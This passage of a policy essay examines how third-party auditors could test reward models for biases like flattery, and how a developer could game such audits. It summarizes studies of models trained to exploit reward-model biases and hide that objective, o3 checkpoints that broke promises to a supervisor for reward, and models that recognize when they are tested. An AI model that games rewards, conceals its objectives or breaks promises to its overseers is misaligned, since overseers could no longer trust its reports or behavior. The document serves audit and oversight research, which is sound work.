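| Prompt source | Where the prompts came from and how the auditor sampled them | 400 prompts drawn at random from the training records, with one pair each |
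| Rewrite checks | The method, the results of control rewrites, and separate effects for adding and removing the attribute | Double rewrites; control rewrites changed the reward by 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05); adding flattery +0.18, removing it −0.12 |
| Effect | The average difference, the standardized effect, their intervals, and the correction for multiple tests | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.24); standardized 0.125 (0.05 to 0.20); significant after Holm's correction for 12 attributes |
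| Categories and cues | A result for every category and every cue, with intervals | Advice 0.36, coding −0.02, fiction 0.09; praise for the user 0.17, praise for the question 0.13 |
| Human check | How many pairs people read, who they were, and how many pairs they rejected | Two readers rejected 3 of 100 pairs |

The example also shows why the category results belong in the standard. Nearly all of the effect comes from requests for advice, where flattery is most likely to do harm, and the overall figure of 0.15 is less than half the figure for those requests.

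The human check is the easiest item to skip, since everything else can run automatically, but it catches mistakes that no statistical test will flag. In one part of the study by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, the program that built the pairs joined unrelated texts about half the time. Anyone who read ten of those pairs would almost certainly have noticed the error.

A hundred pairs per attribute is a reasonable minimum. If readers find no faulty pairs among 100 random ones, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the whole set are faulty. If they find three, as in the table, the true share could be as high as 8.5%. The readers should not see the rewards, which might influence their judgment. For a dialect test, they should speak the dialect.

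## Judging how far a measured preference will change behavior

An extra 0.2 points of reward for flattery could make flattery seven times as common in the trained model, or leave it almost unchanged. The result depends mostly on the developer's training settings and how often the starting model already flatters, which matched pairs don't measure.

### From reward to probability

Developers typically train a model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the model has only two answers to a prompt, a flattering one ($F$) and a plain one ($P$). Shifting a tiny amount of probability from $P$ to $F$ changes the average reward in proportion to the gap $r_F - r_P$. It changes the penalty in proportion to

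$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(F)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(F)} - \log\frac{\pi(P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(P)}\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities in the trained and starting models. The bracket is zero when training begins and grows as flattery becomes more common. The shift is worth making as long as it adds more reward than penalty. At the best balance the two are equal, which gives

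$$\frac{\pi(F)}{\pi(P)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(F)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(P)} \times e^{(r_F - r_P)/\beta}$$

The same argument works for any two answers. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1, as in the formula from Rafailov and colleagues. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this is the only maximum.

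Suppose that 1% of the starting model's answers flatter the user, and that they differ from the rest only in the flattery. With an extra reward of 0.2 for flattery and a penalty strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 7.4 to 99, so about 7% of answers flatter. If the developer halves the penalty strength to 0.05, the multiplier is $e^4$, or about 55, and the share rises to about 36%. An extra reward of 1.0, five times as large, would raise the share to only 2.7% if the penalty strength were 1.

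The reward effect is of little use for predicting how far behavior will change without the penalty strength. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying every reward by a constant changes training in exactly the same way as dividing the penalty strength by that constant. The standardized effect is useful for comparing reward models, but predicting the change in behavior requires the raw effect.

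The exponential also magnifies uncertainty. The invented flattery audit found an effect of 0.15 points, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.24. If the starting model flatters in 10% of answers and the penalty strength is 0.1, the formula predicts flattery in 33% of answers after training, with an interval from 17% to 55%.

### Models without a separate reward model

Rearranging the formula gives the implied reward of a model trained by direct preference optimization:

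$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. Suppose training tripled the probability of the flattering answer and multiplied that of the plain answer by 1.5. The odds of flattery have doubled, so with a penalty strength of 0.1 the implied effect is $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about 0.07 points. The auditor gets these probabilities by running both models on the same text and adding up the log-probabilities of the text's tokens, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

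An implied reward describes a change in behavior that has already happened, so nobody has to predict whether it will carry over. Readers can still misjudge the size of the change, because the implied reward also depends on the penalty strength. Doubling the odds gives an implied reward of 0.07 points at a penalty strength of 0.1, but 0.007 at 0.01. Auditors should therefore report the change in odds as well.

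An auditor who has only the models' answers has a much harder job. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred rewards by comparing a model's answers before and after training. Many rewards can explain the same answers, so their method estimates a range of plausible ones. They tested it on toxicity in models of about a billion parameters or fewer, which is very different from auditing a frontier model for subtle preferences.

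### Weights and starting rates

When a developer adds several rewards together, the formula uses the total. Training multiplies the odds by

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k\right)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of signal $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the attribute effect in that signal. The table shows what the formula predicts for the same 0.2-point effect under different conditions, assuming that no other signal responds to flattery.

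| Weight | Penalty strength | Flattery before training | Odds multiplied by | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 7.4 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1% | 55 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 7.4 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001% | 7.4 | 0.007% |

These figures assume that all flattering answers to a prompt earn the same reward, but in practice their rewards differ. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the direction of the change depends on the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ in each group of answers, and a few very high rewards can dominate that average.

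In a hypothetical case, every plain answer scores 0.2, nine in ten flattering answers score 0, and the tenth scores 1. Training can encourage flattery here even though flattering answers score lower on average (0.1). With a penalty strength of 1, the odds of flattery fall slightly. With a strength of 0.1, they rise about 300-fold, because training strongly favors the one flattering answer in ten that scores 1. The auditor should therefore report both the average difference between matched pairs and the spread of those differences, especially at the top.

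Training also responds to the features that accompany an attribute, which matched pairs are built to remove. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied a model whose biased answers were systematically better than its others. Three reward models designed to resist such biases still gave the biased answers higher average rewards. Even a reward model whose scores did not depend on the bias itself would have encouraged it, because the biased answers were better.

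### How real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes a model that can produce any mix of answers and is trained until it reaches the best one. Real training may stop far short of that. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) gave reward models a preference for answers containing an odd string of characters when a document contained a certain marker. The marker raised the reward for such answers by 0.48 points on one dataset and 0.53 on another. After reinforcement learning, the marker made the trained models only about 8% and 13% more likely to write the string.

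The penalty strengths in these experiments were 0.01 and 0.04. Dividing 0.48 by 0.04 gives an exponent of 12, which would multiply the odds by about 160,000. The comparison is loose, since the researchers scored the same kind of answer under two different prompts rather than two answers to one prompt, but that hardly explains so large a gap. They describe the result as 17% to 23% of the reward model's bias reaching the trained model. An auditor shouldn't use these percentages as a conversion rate, because they come from dividing a change in log-probability by a number of reward points, and reward points have no fixed size.

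The same experiments show why the starting model matters. Training can reinforce an answer only if the model sometimes writes it, and a single rare symbol may never come up. Chen and colleagues therefore told the model in the prompt to write the string. If the starting model never does something, a reward model's strong preference for it may have no effect, at least until a later starting model does it.

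Earlier training can also reduce the change. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), researchers trained Llama 3 8B on preference data with and without first training it to imitate 100,000 example answers. The model's covert biases about different groups of speakers changed less when it had first learned to imitate the examples.

In other cases, behavior changes more than the formula predicts. In theory, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. But according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that cannot represent the ideal mix of answers may collapse onto a few high-scoring ones if the penalty is weak. A small preference could then determine which answers remain.

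A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. As the model being trained moves away from such answers, it produces more answers that score well because the reward model is wrong, and quality can fall while the reward keeps rising. This problem is called over-optimization, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites evidence that direct preference optimization has a similar one. An attribute effect measured on the starting model's answers may therefore be wrong for answers that appear late in training, so the auditor should repeat the test with pairs built from the finished model's answers.

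### Biased rewards and the models they train

Reward tests seem to predict the direction in which behavior will change. Shapira and colleagues gave models questions that included a false suggestion from the user. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

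The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on questions where the reward favored agreement, and less likely on the others. This held even though a different model had written the answers for the original test. An auditor could run the same selection test on a developer's starting model without training anything, but it would show only the direction and rough size of the change in behavior.

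Liu and colleagues came closer to testing the whole process. They edited a reward model so that it relied less on attributes such as length and sycophancy, then trained the same two small models with each version, original and edited. An AI judge rated the trained models' answers.

| Model | Stage | Sycophancy | Unnecessary verbosity | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 0.06 | 0.53 | 274 |
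| Qwen3-4B | Trained with original rewards | 0.08 | 0.74 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained with edited rewards | 0.04 | 0.58 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 0.06 | 0.66 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Trained with original rewards | 0.11 | 0.70 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Trained with edited rewards | 0.03 | 0.55 | 291 |

The original rewards made both Qwen and Llama wordier and more sycophantic, and the edit removed most or all of the increase. But the same reward model raised the verbosity score by 0.21 in Qwen and only 0.04 in Llama, while sycophancy rose more in Llama. The sycophancy differences are small, and the edit could change several attributes at once, so the experiment can't establish how much any one preference will change behavior.

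Bias can also spread beyond the task where it began. In an experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, models that picked up gender stereotypes about jobs also gave more stereotyped movie recommendations. These models learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning might not have the same effect. Still, a check of the trained model should include tasks that the reward test did not.

All of these experiments used models far smaller than those a mandate would cover. The results support testing reward models for unwanted preferences, but they don't establish a threshold above which a preference becomes harmful.

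### What a pass mark would guarantee

A legislator may still want a numerical limit. Suppose a reward model failed its audit if it gave flattery more than 0.2 extra points. A developer whose model gave 0.25 could pass by dividing all its rewards and its penalty strength by ten, which wouldn't change the training. A limit on the standardized effect would prevent this, but the 7% and 36% cases would still get the same result, since they differ only in penalty strength.

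A better pass mark would limit the total weighted effect divided by the penalty strength. At a limit of 0.1, ideal training could multiply the odds of flattery by at most 1.11, compared with training on a reward that ignored flattery. A 1% chance of flattery would rise to at most about 1.1%, and a 50% chance to about 52.5%. This guarantee would hold only if every pair met the limit, since an average can hide the few high-scoring answers that matter most. It would also fail if real training departed from the formula, as it did in the experiments above.

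A test on a fixed set of answers also cannot show that a developer has corrected a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this by keeping the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and changing only the starting model. Depending on that model, the correction can succeed, replace one bias with another, or overcorrect and make the trained model's answers worse. No score calculated from the test answers can distinguish these outcomes, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer.

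The problem also occurs in practice. When the researchers penalized length in training, accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. They also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four leading models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them the link between reward and length was stronger than before the correction. An auditor who based the pass mark on the overall correlation would have approved all of them.

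Accuracy scores have a similar weakness. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares eight strong reward models that share a lineage with the model they trained. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the trained models' results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the lowest-scoring reward model produced the best trained model. One explanation, from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), is that some of a reward model's mistakes are harmless or even helpful in training.

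A test designed for the trait in question can better predict how a trained model will behave. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers used 17 reward models to train the same starting model. Scores on their cultural awareness test explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained models' performance, though part of it remained unexplained. Scores on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%.

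The auditor should therefore report, alongside each attribute effect, the signal's weight in training, the penalty strength, and how often the attribute appears in the answers of both the starting model and the trained model. If a signal applies only to some prompts, as OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward did, the auditor should also report the share of prompts it applies to and check the trained model's answers to other prompts.

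Testing the reward is useful even when behavior is what matters, because the trained model's answers alone don't reveal whether a habit came from the reward or from the starting model. Small changes in behavior also take many answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 7%, an auditor would need about 160 answers from each model. For a rise from 1% to 1.2%, the auditor would need about 43,000 from each. A few hundred matched pairs can reveal a small preference in the reward with much less testing, and the developer can remove it before the next training run makes it larger.

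A threshold is more useful for deciding how much testing a model needs than for deciding whether it passes. If the weighted effect divided by the penalty strength exceeded a set level, the auditor would have to test enough of the trained model's answers to detect the predicted change. Below that level, a smaller test would be enough, but the law should still require it.

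## Deciding what the auditor may see

Users interact only with the trained model, so a legislator could reasonably ask why auditors should look at the reward model. Auditing only the trained model would avoid many of the difficulties of a reward audit. The auditor would measure behavior directly, so nobody would have to define a reward signal or predict how much of a preference will survive training. The developer would keep its trade secrets, and any researcher with a subscription could check the results.

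Testing the trained model is largely enough for attributes the auditor already has on a list. If a model writes weaker reference letters for women, enough prompts that differ only in the person's gender will reveal it, whatever happened in training. The trained model's answers are less informative when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, or when the model behaves differently during a test.

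### A model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had deliberately given a hidden flaw. They first invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate and a penalty for advising people to see a doctor. They trained the model on AI-written documents, including fake research abstracts and company memos, that presented these biases as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, using imitation followed by reinforcement learning. They did not reward it for exploiting the other five.

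The model began to exploit those five as well, for example by ending poems with extra lines about the poem itself. The researchers also showed it several news articles, one of which reported a newly invented bias toward blocks of computer code, and asked it about a different one. The model sometimes added a pointless code block to its answer. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models favor. They had also trained it to keep this objective secret.

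Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace a strange behavior to the model's beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found the planted documents by examining the model's internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found them through odd behavior in chats, then internal features | 31 |
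| 3 | Weights and training data, but no tools for finding internal features | Found them by questioning the model and searching the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never found the objective, and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors | More than 70 |

The internal features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret by looking at the texts that activate them. Team 3 instead started the model's answers for it, with a fake private note about what it should remember not to mention. Some of the completions mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. (A made-up name that kept recurring in the documents got them there slightly sooner.)

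Team 3 had the weights but only queried the model, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the training data. Team 4 noticed many odd behaviors but couldn't rule out that Anthropic had simply trained the model to do each one.

No team saw the reward used in training, so the experiment doesn't directly test how useful it is to audit one. A perfect audit of that reward would have revealed 47 biases, but not the five behaviors that had no effect on it. An auditor who examines rewards therefore still needs to test the trained model.

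### How far the experiment generalizes

This case proves that a team can spend 70 hours questioning a model without learning why it behaves as it does. Because the case was deliberately built, it can't establish how often that would happen with ordinary models. The researchers had trained the model not to reveal the reason for its behavior, which made Team 4's job harder, and had spelled out the biases in the training data, which made the job easier for the other teams. The teams also varied in size and background, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's success with implanted behaviors may not carry over to those that arise naturally.

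Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later implanted the same biases in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained it to conceal them. A prompting trick that had extracted information about the biases from Anthropic's model in 11.4% of attempts almost never worked on the Llama model.

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used this replica to compare reviewers with different access. The model flagged none of its own biased answers. An unaltered Llama that could only read the answers flagged 46% of the biased ones. The researchers then trained an add-on that makes the model review its own work honestly. Although its training examples included none of the 52 biases, it flagged 96.6% of the biased answers and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the clean ones. An auditor could use this method only with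 permission to fine-tune the model.

Comparing the model with an earlier version can also help. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary web text to the replica and to the original Llama, and compared the scores each gave to possible next words. The words whose scores had risen most, including "chocolate," pointed to about a third of the biases. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it needs these scores from both versions, which a chat window doesn't provide.

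Even so, the underlying objective is hard to find. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained another kind of add-on to make models report what they had learned. It revealed 16 of the replica's 52 behaviors, but never the objective of pleasing reward models. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The company tested the tool on its original model. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, AI agents using the tool without the training data identified the cause in 12% of runs, while agents that relied on conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did.

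### Evidence from a real training run

Researchers had built all of these models to misbehave. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) instead examined intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

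The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

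The documents gave the models a belief about the grader, but the tendency to act on it developed during ordinary reinforcement learning. The percentages come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that the public used. Still, they weaken the case for auditing only finished models. A model that behaves well because it believes that graders reward good behavior would pass such an audit, but might behave differently once it believed otherwise. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recommends looking for this tendency during training as well as after release.

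Models can also recognize when they are being tested, so even an audit of the trained model works better with help from the developer. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how often conversations from an automated audit could pass for real use. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditing program had real instructions, tool definitions and code. In this case, the added realism made no significant difference to how often the models cheated.

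### Training-run assessments

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published in July, proposes that outsiders review how a developer trained a model as well as how the finished model behaves. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, rather than flattery or dialect. It divides the reviews into three tiers:

- In checkpoint tests, the assessor tests intermediate versions of the model, known as checkpoints, without seeing the training data.
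- In data inspections, the assessor examines what went into training. This includes the example answers, the practice tasks, the reward models, and the model's own attempts at the tasks with their scores.
- In process reviews, the developer hands over a record of the problems it noticed during training and what it did about them.

An attribute audit of a reward model would be part of a data inspection, but the other tiers would also help the auditor. An auditor with limited time could, for example, use an earlier checkpoint to choose which questions to ask. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) identified the fifth of its test questions on which pressure from the user most changed the answers of Tülu-3 70B, an open model, and then tried to predict that list from other models. A list drawn from Tülu's previous training stage was 90% correct, compared with 50% for one drawn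 from a different model with the same base.

A process review could show whether a developer had fixed a fault or covered it up. If a model flatters users, the developer can correct the reward or add training examples of plain speaking. Either might produce a good test result, but adding examples alone would leave a reward that still favors flattery, which could cause the same problem in the next training run.

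Apollo gives several reasons for using outside assessors. Developers' staff are short of time and have little commercial reason to look for faults that don't show up in the product. Even a thorough internal review wouldn't convince anyone who can't see the evidence, whereas an outside assessor could inspect confidential material and publish only the conclusion. Assessors could also specialize and work with several developers.

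However, Apollo concedes that developers have far more context and expertise on their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly acquire. It therefore doubts that assessments will pay for themselves by catching broken reward models early, since developers are already good at finding faults that hurt performance. Outsiders are more useful for finding faults that a developer has less reason to look for. A penalty for a dialect is one such fault, because it needn't make the model worse at coding and the affected users can't easily notice it.

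Apollo plans to conduct these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption. Its argument about delay still seems sound. Outsiders usually test a finished model just before launch, when each extra day of testing delays the release, but they could assess a training run while it is still going on.

### Four levels of access to a reward model

A law could give the auditor anything from a list of scores to a complete copy of the reward model. Each level in the table includes the measurements from the levels above it.

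| Access | What the auditor can measure | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the auditor's tests | Attribute effects for a fixed set of matched pairs | The scores for those answers |
| The auditor queries the reward model | Effects found through follow-up tests and open-ended searches | Scores in bulk, which could help a rival train a copy |
| The auditor works under supervision on the developer's machines | Effects on real training prompts, how often an attribute appears in training, the likely change in behavior, and causes inside the reward model | Training methods and settings, which an auditor could remember |
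| The auditor receives the weights and training data | The same, without supervision or the developer's limits on computing time | Everything, including to anyone who steals it from the auditor |

If the developer runs the tests, its secrets are fairly safe, but the auditor has to choose every matched pair in advance and can't investigate a surprising result. Sound measurements also require prompts from the developer's own training data. If the auditor can't see those prompts, the developer has to create the pairs too, and nobody independent can check their quality. The developer would also see every test question, which makes cheating easier.

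One improvement is to give auditors a mock model and mock data, on which they would develop their tests before submitting them to run on the real ones. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) mentions this as a proposal for AI audits generally. For reward models, an open model could serve as the mock.

Query access lets the auditor ask follow-up questions, as long as the developer connects the auditor to the reward model it really used. It also creates a risk that someone will copy the model. Testing 200 attributes with 400 pairs each would return scores for 80,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on about 77,000 comparisons, so a rival with the audit data might be able to train a rough copy. Matched pairs are poorly suited to this because the two answers are nearly identical, but an auditor with unrestricted queries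 could send pairs that are more useful for copying.

A developer might offer to reveal only which answer in each pair scored higher. That would protect more of its work, and the auditor could still detect a preference. But it would hide the size of that preference in reward points, which the auditor needs to predict behavior.

The prediction also requires the signal's weight and the penalty strength, which the auditor cannot learn from queries. Under supervised access, the auditor could look up both and count how often flattery appears in the answers from the training run.

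Such settings are the hardest secrets to protect. Apollo distinguishes between diffuse secrets, such as training data, which are valuable only in bulk, and concentrated secrets, such as a detail of an algorithm, which fit in a few sentences. A developer can protect diffuse secrets by keeping them on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves. But an auditor can remember a concentrated secret, such as the value of a setting, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement to protect it.

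However, the published report needn't reveal the settings, because the auditor could publish the weighted effect divided by the penalty strength. An effect of 0.2 gives a result of 0.1 with a weight of 0.5 and a penalty strength of 1, but also with a weight of 0.05 and a penalty strength of 0.1. A rival could work out the ratio of the two settings but not their individual values.

An auditor who can already run any process on a model gains little from being given the weights. In Casper and colleagues' list of the techniques that each kind of access allows, the only one this auditor lacks is copying the weights. A law could therefore let the developer keep the weights and still allow the auditor every other technique.

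### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues object to audits in which outsiders can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Queries also don't let the auditor study a system's parts separately. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

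An auditor with access to a model's internals could look for stronger evidence that a fault is absent. In one published example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to conservative or liberal users. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user it was talking to, that would be better evidence that it doesn't pander than any number of even-handed answers. An auditor could apply the same test to a reward model, and could also calculate which changes to an answer would raise the reward fastest instead of guessing.

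This argument is weaker against querying a reward model than against querying a chatbot. Outsiders normally can't reach the reward model, so an auditor who can query it is already studying one part of the system separately. Queries also measure an attribute effect directly, because the effect is the difference between two of the reward model's outputs.

Later evidence complicates the argument for chatbots too. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another AI write many text fragments for the model to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. It used only the model's inputs and outputs, and none of the tools that examined the model's internals did as well.

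The best tool's advantage largely disappeared, though, for models that had learned their behavior from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The agent also had no access to training data, which had been decisive in Anthropic's experiment. Even Team 1's success with internal features depended less on them than it first appeared. Marks and colleagues later ran a simple text search of the training data using the sentence the team had fed to the model, and a planted document was the 20th result.

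Asking the model about itself is a poor substitute for either kind of access. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training to Llama 3.3 70B and to the replica with the 52 biases, and found both models' answers about themselves unreliable.

For a mandate, the evidence favors giving the auditor query access to every covered signal and supervised access to the training prompts, the scored answers, the settings and a few checkpoints. Supervised access to the reward model's internals is worth allowing when the auditor needs to trace a fault, but not every audit needs it.

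### Keeping trade secrets

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that access to technical information makes audits more reliable but also increases the security risk. The safeguards they list include giving different auditors different levels of access, using a closed "clean room," and limiting the time and rate of access. These safeguards are meant for a company's internal auditors, but they would suit third-party auditors at least as well.

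Other industries already manage the risk of sharing sensitive information with outsiders. Financial auditors see information that could move share prices, and chip factories handle the designs of competing customers. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues point out that rival companies regularly try to hire a developer's employees, who may therefore be a bigger risk than auditors.

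Apollo also suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighboring checkpoints. Both are sensible ways for developers and assessors to learn to work together, but neither would satisfy a mandate, because the audit has to cover the signals used to train the model the public is using.

Developers will sometimes have good reason to refuse a request, because even one that looks harmless can reveal too much. For example, Casper and colleagues note that an outsider could reconstruct a model's weights from certain internal calculations. They suggest a process for developers to challenge specific requests and get a ruling. The law should require someone other than the developer to make that ruling, and set a short deadline for it. If the developer wins, the auditor should have to state in the report which tests the refusal prevented.

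## Making the audit hard to game

Access to a reward model helps little if the auditor tests the wrong prompts, or a different model from the one that shaped the product. New York's hiring audits often had similar problems. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year finding the 116 audits in their study. These came from 44 reports by 11 auditing firms, and each audit covered one tool and one type of job.

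### What the New York audits measured

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning a tool's results for real applicants. Another 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source for the remaining 9%. Some of the test data had no visible connection with the tool. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from Python's random-number function. Random scores are about equally likely to be high for every group, so in a large sample the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Another audit's test data gave every group the same selection rate. A third relied entirely on test data and came with a dashboard that marked every result green.

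The historical data had a different weakness, because auditors may pool applicants from several employers that use the same tool, even though employers set their own cut-off scores. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes very few of its own applicants, and readers often couldn't tell how many it included. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all audited by DCI Consulting Group, seemed to share some identical results for tools made by the vendor HireVue. Pooling may innocently explain the matches, but the researchers could not confirm this.

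Audits were also hard to compare over time. Without version numbers, nobody could tell whether a new ratio meant the tool had changed. Some 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's. Some employers and auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared before they saved it properly.

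In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. An audit that covers every category has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations), and small groups can easily produce a low one by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate.

### How missing data affects a ratio

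A ratio above 0.8 wasn't very reassuring either, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Several lacked it for a large majority of applicants. The required calculations leave these people out, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including them could change the ratio.

Take the earlier example of a tool that selects 40 of 100 women when the top rate is 0.5, for a reported ratio of 0.8. Now suppose that another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 0.27, and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 0.6, and the ratio would be 1.2. In general, if $s$ of a group's $a$ known applicants were selected and $x$ applicants are of unknown group, then

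$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Dividing both ends by the top group's rate gives the range for the ratio. (At a rate of 0.6, women would themselves be the most-selected group. Their official ratio would be 1, and the other group's would be 0.83.)

By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an upper limit, because the missing applicants can't all belong to every group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Under that assumption, if women were half of the known applicants in the example, 25 of the 50 missing applicants would be women, and the range would narrow to between 0.64 and 1.04. The true share is hard to estimate because people who withhold their race or sex may differ from people who state it.

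An auditor can narrow the range without learning anyone's sex by reporting the selection rate of the applicants whose group is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues recommend this, but New York doesn't require it. If the tool selected 20 of the 50, the worst case is that all 30 it rejected were women and none of the 20 it selected were. With the top rate still at 0.5, the ratio would be between 0.62 and 1.0.

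### Breaches and permitted weaknesses

Only a small part of this seems to have broken the law. The table compares the findings with the final rule from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

| Finding | Status under the rule |
|---|---|
| No date of first use could be found (86% of audits) | Probably a breach where an employer posted the audit, since employers must publish the date |
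| Impact ratios above 1 (54% of audits) | Conflicts with the definition, which divides by the highest group's rate |
| No 2024 successor found for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023 | A breach only if the employer kept using the tool |
| Scores from a random-number function | Arguably a breach, because the rule defines a scoring rate by scores that the tool calculated |
| Other artificial test data | Legal if there was too little historical data and the summary explains the source |
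| Pooled data | Legal if the employer contributed some data or had never used the tool |
| Missing race or sex | Legal if the summary gives the number of people |
| No version number | Legal |
| New report posted over the old one | Apparently legal, because the duty to publish covers only the most recent audit |

Employers may rely on test data when they have too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. But to let best practices develop, the guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets no standard for either significance or test data. It also forbids auditors to infer anyone's race or sex, which is a reasonable protection for applicants but means that auditors can't fill in missing demographic data.

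Stricter enforcement would therefore have left most of these weaknesses in place. A law on reward models would itself have to specify the data, the version and the tests. It would also have to anticipate at least four ways developers could try to pass without fixing anything.

### Unrepresentative prompts

A developer that supplies the prompts can choose ones on which its reward model behaves well. In the invented flattery audit, nearly all of the effect came from requests for advice, so an audit made up mostly of coding prompts would look clean. The auditor should draw the prompts at random from the training logs, but then someone has to make sure that the logs are genuine. One method has three steps:

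1. During training, the developer records each prompt and answer, the score from each signal and the total reward.
2. It regularly runs the new records through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and sends the fingerprint to the regulator. Finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
3. After training, the auditor picks records with random numbers and checks them against the fingerprints.

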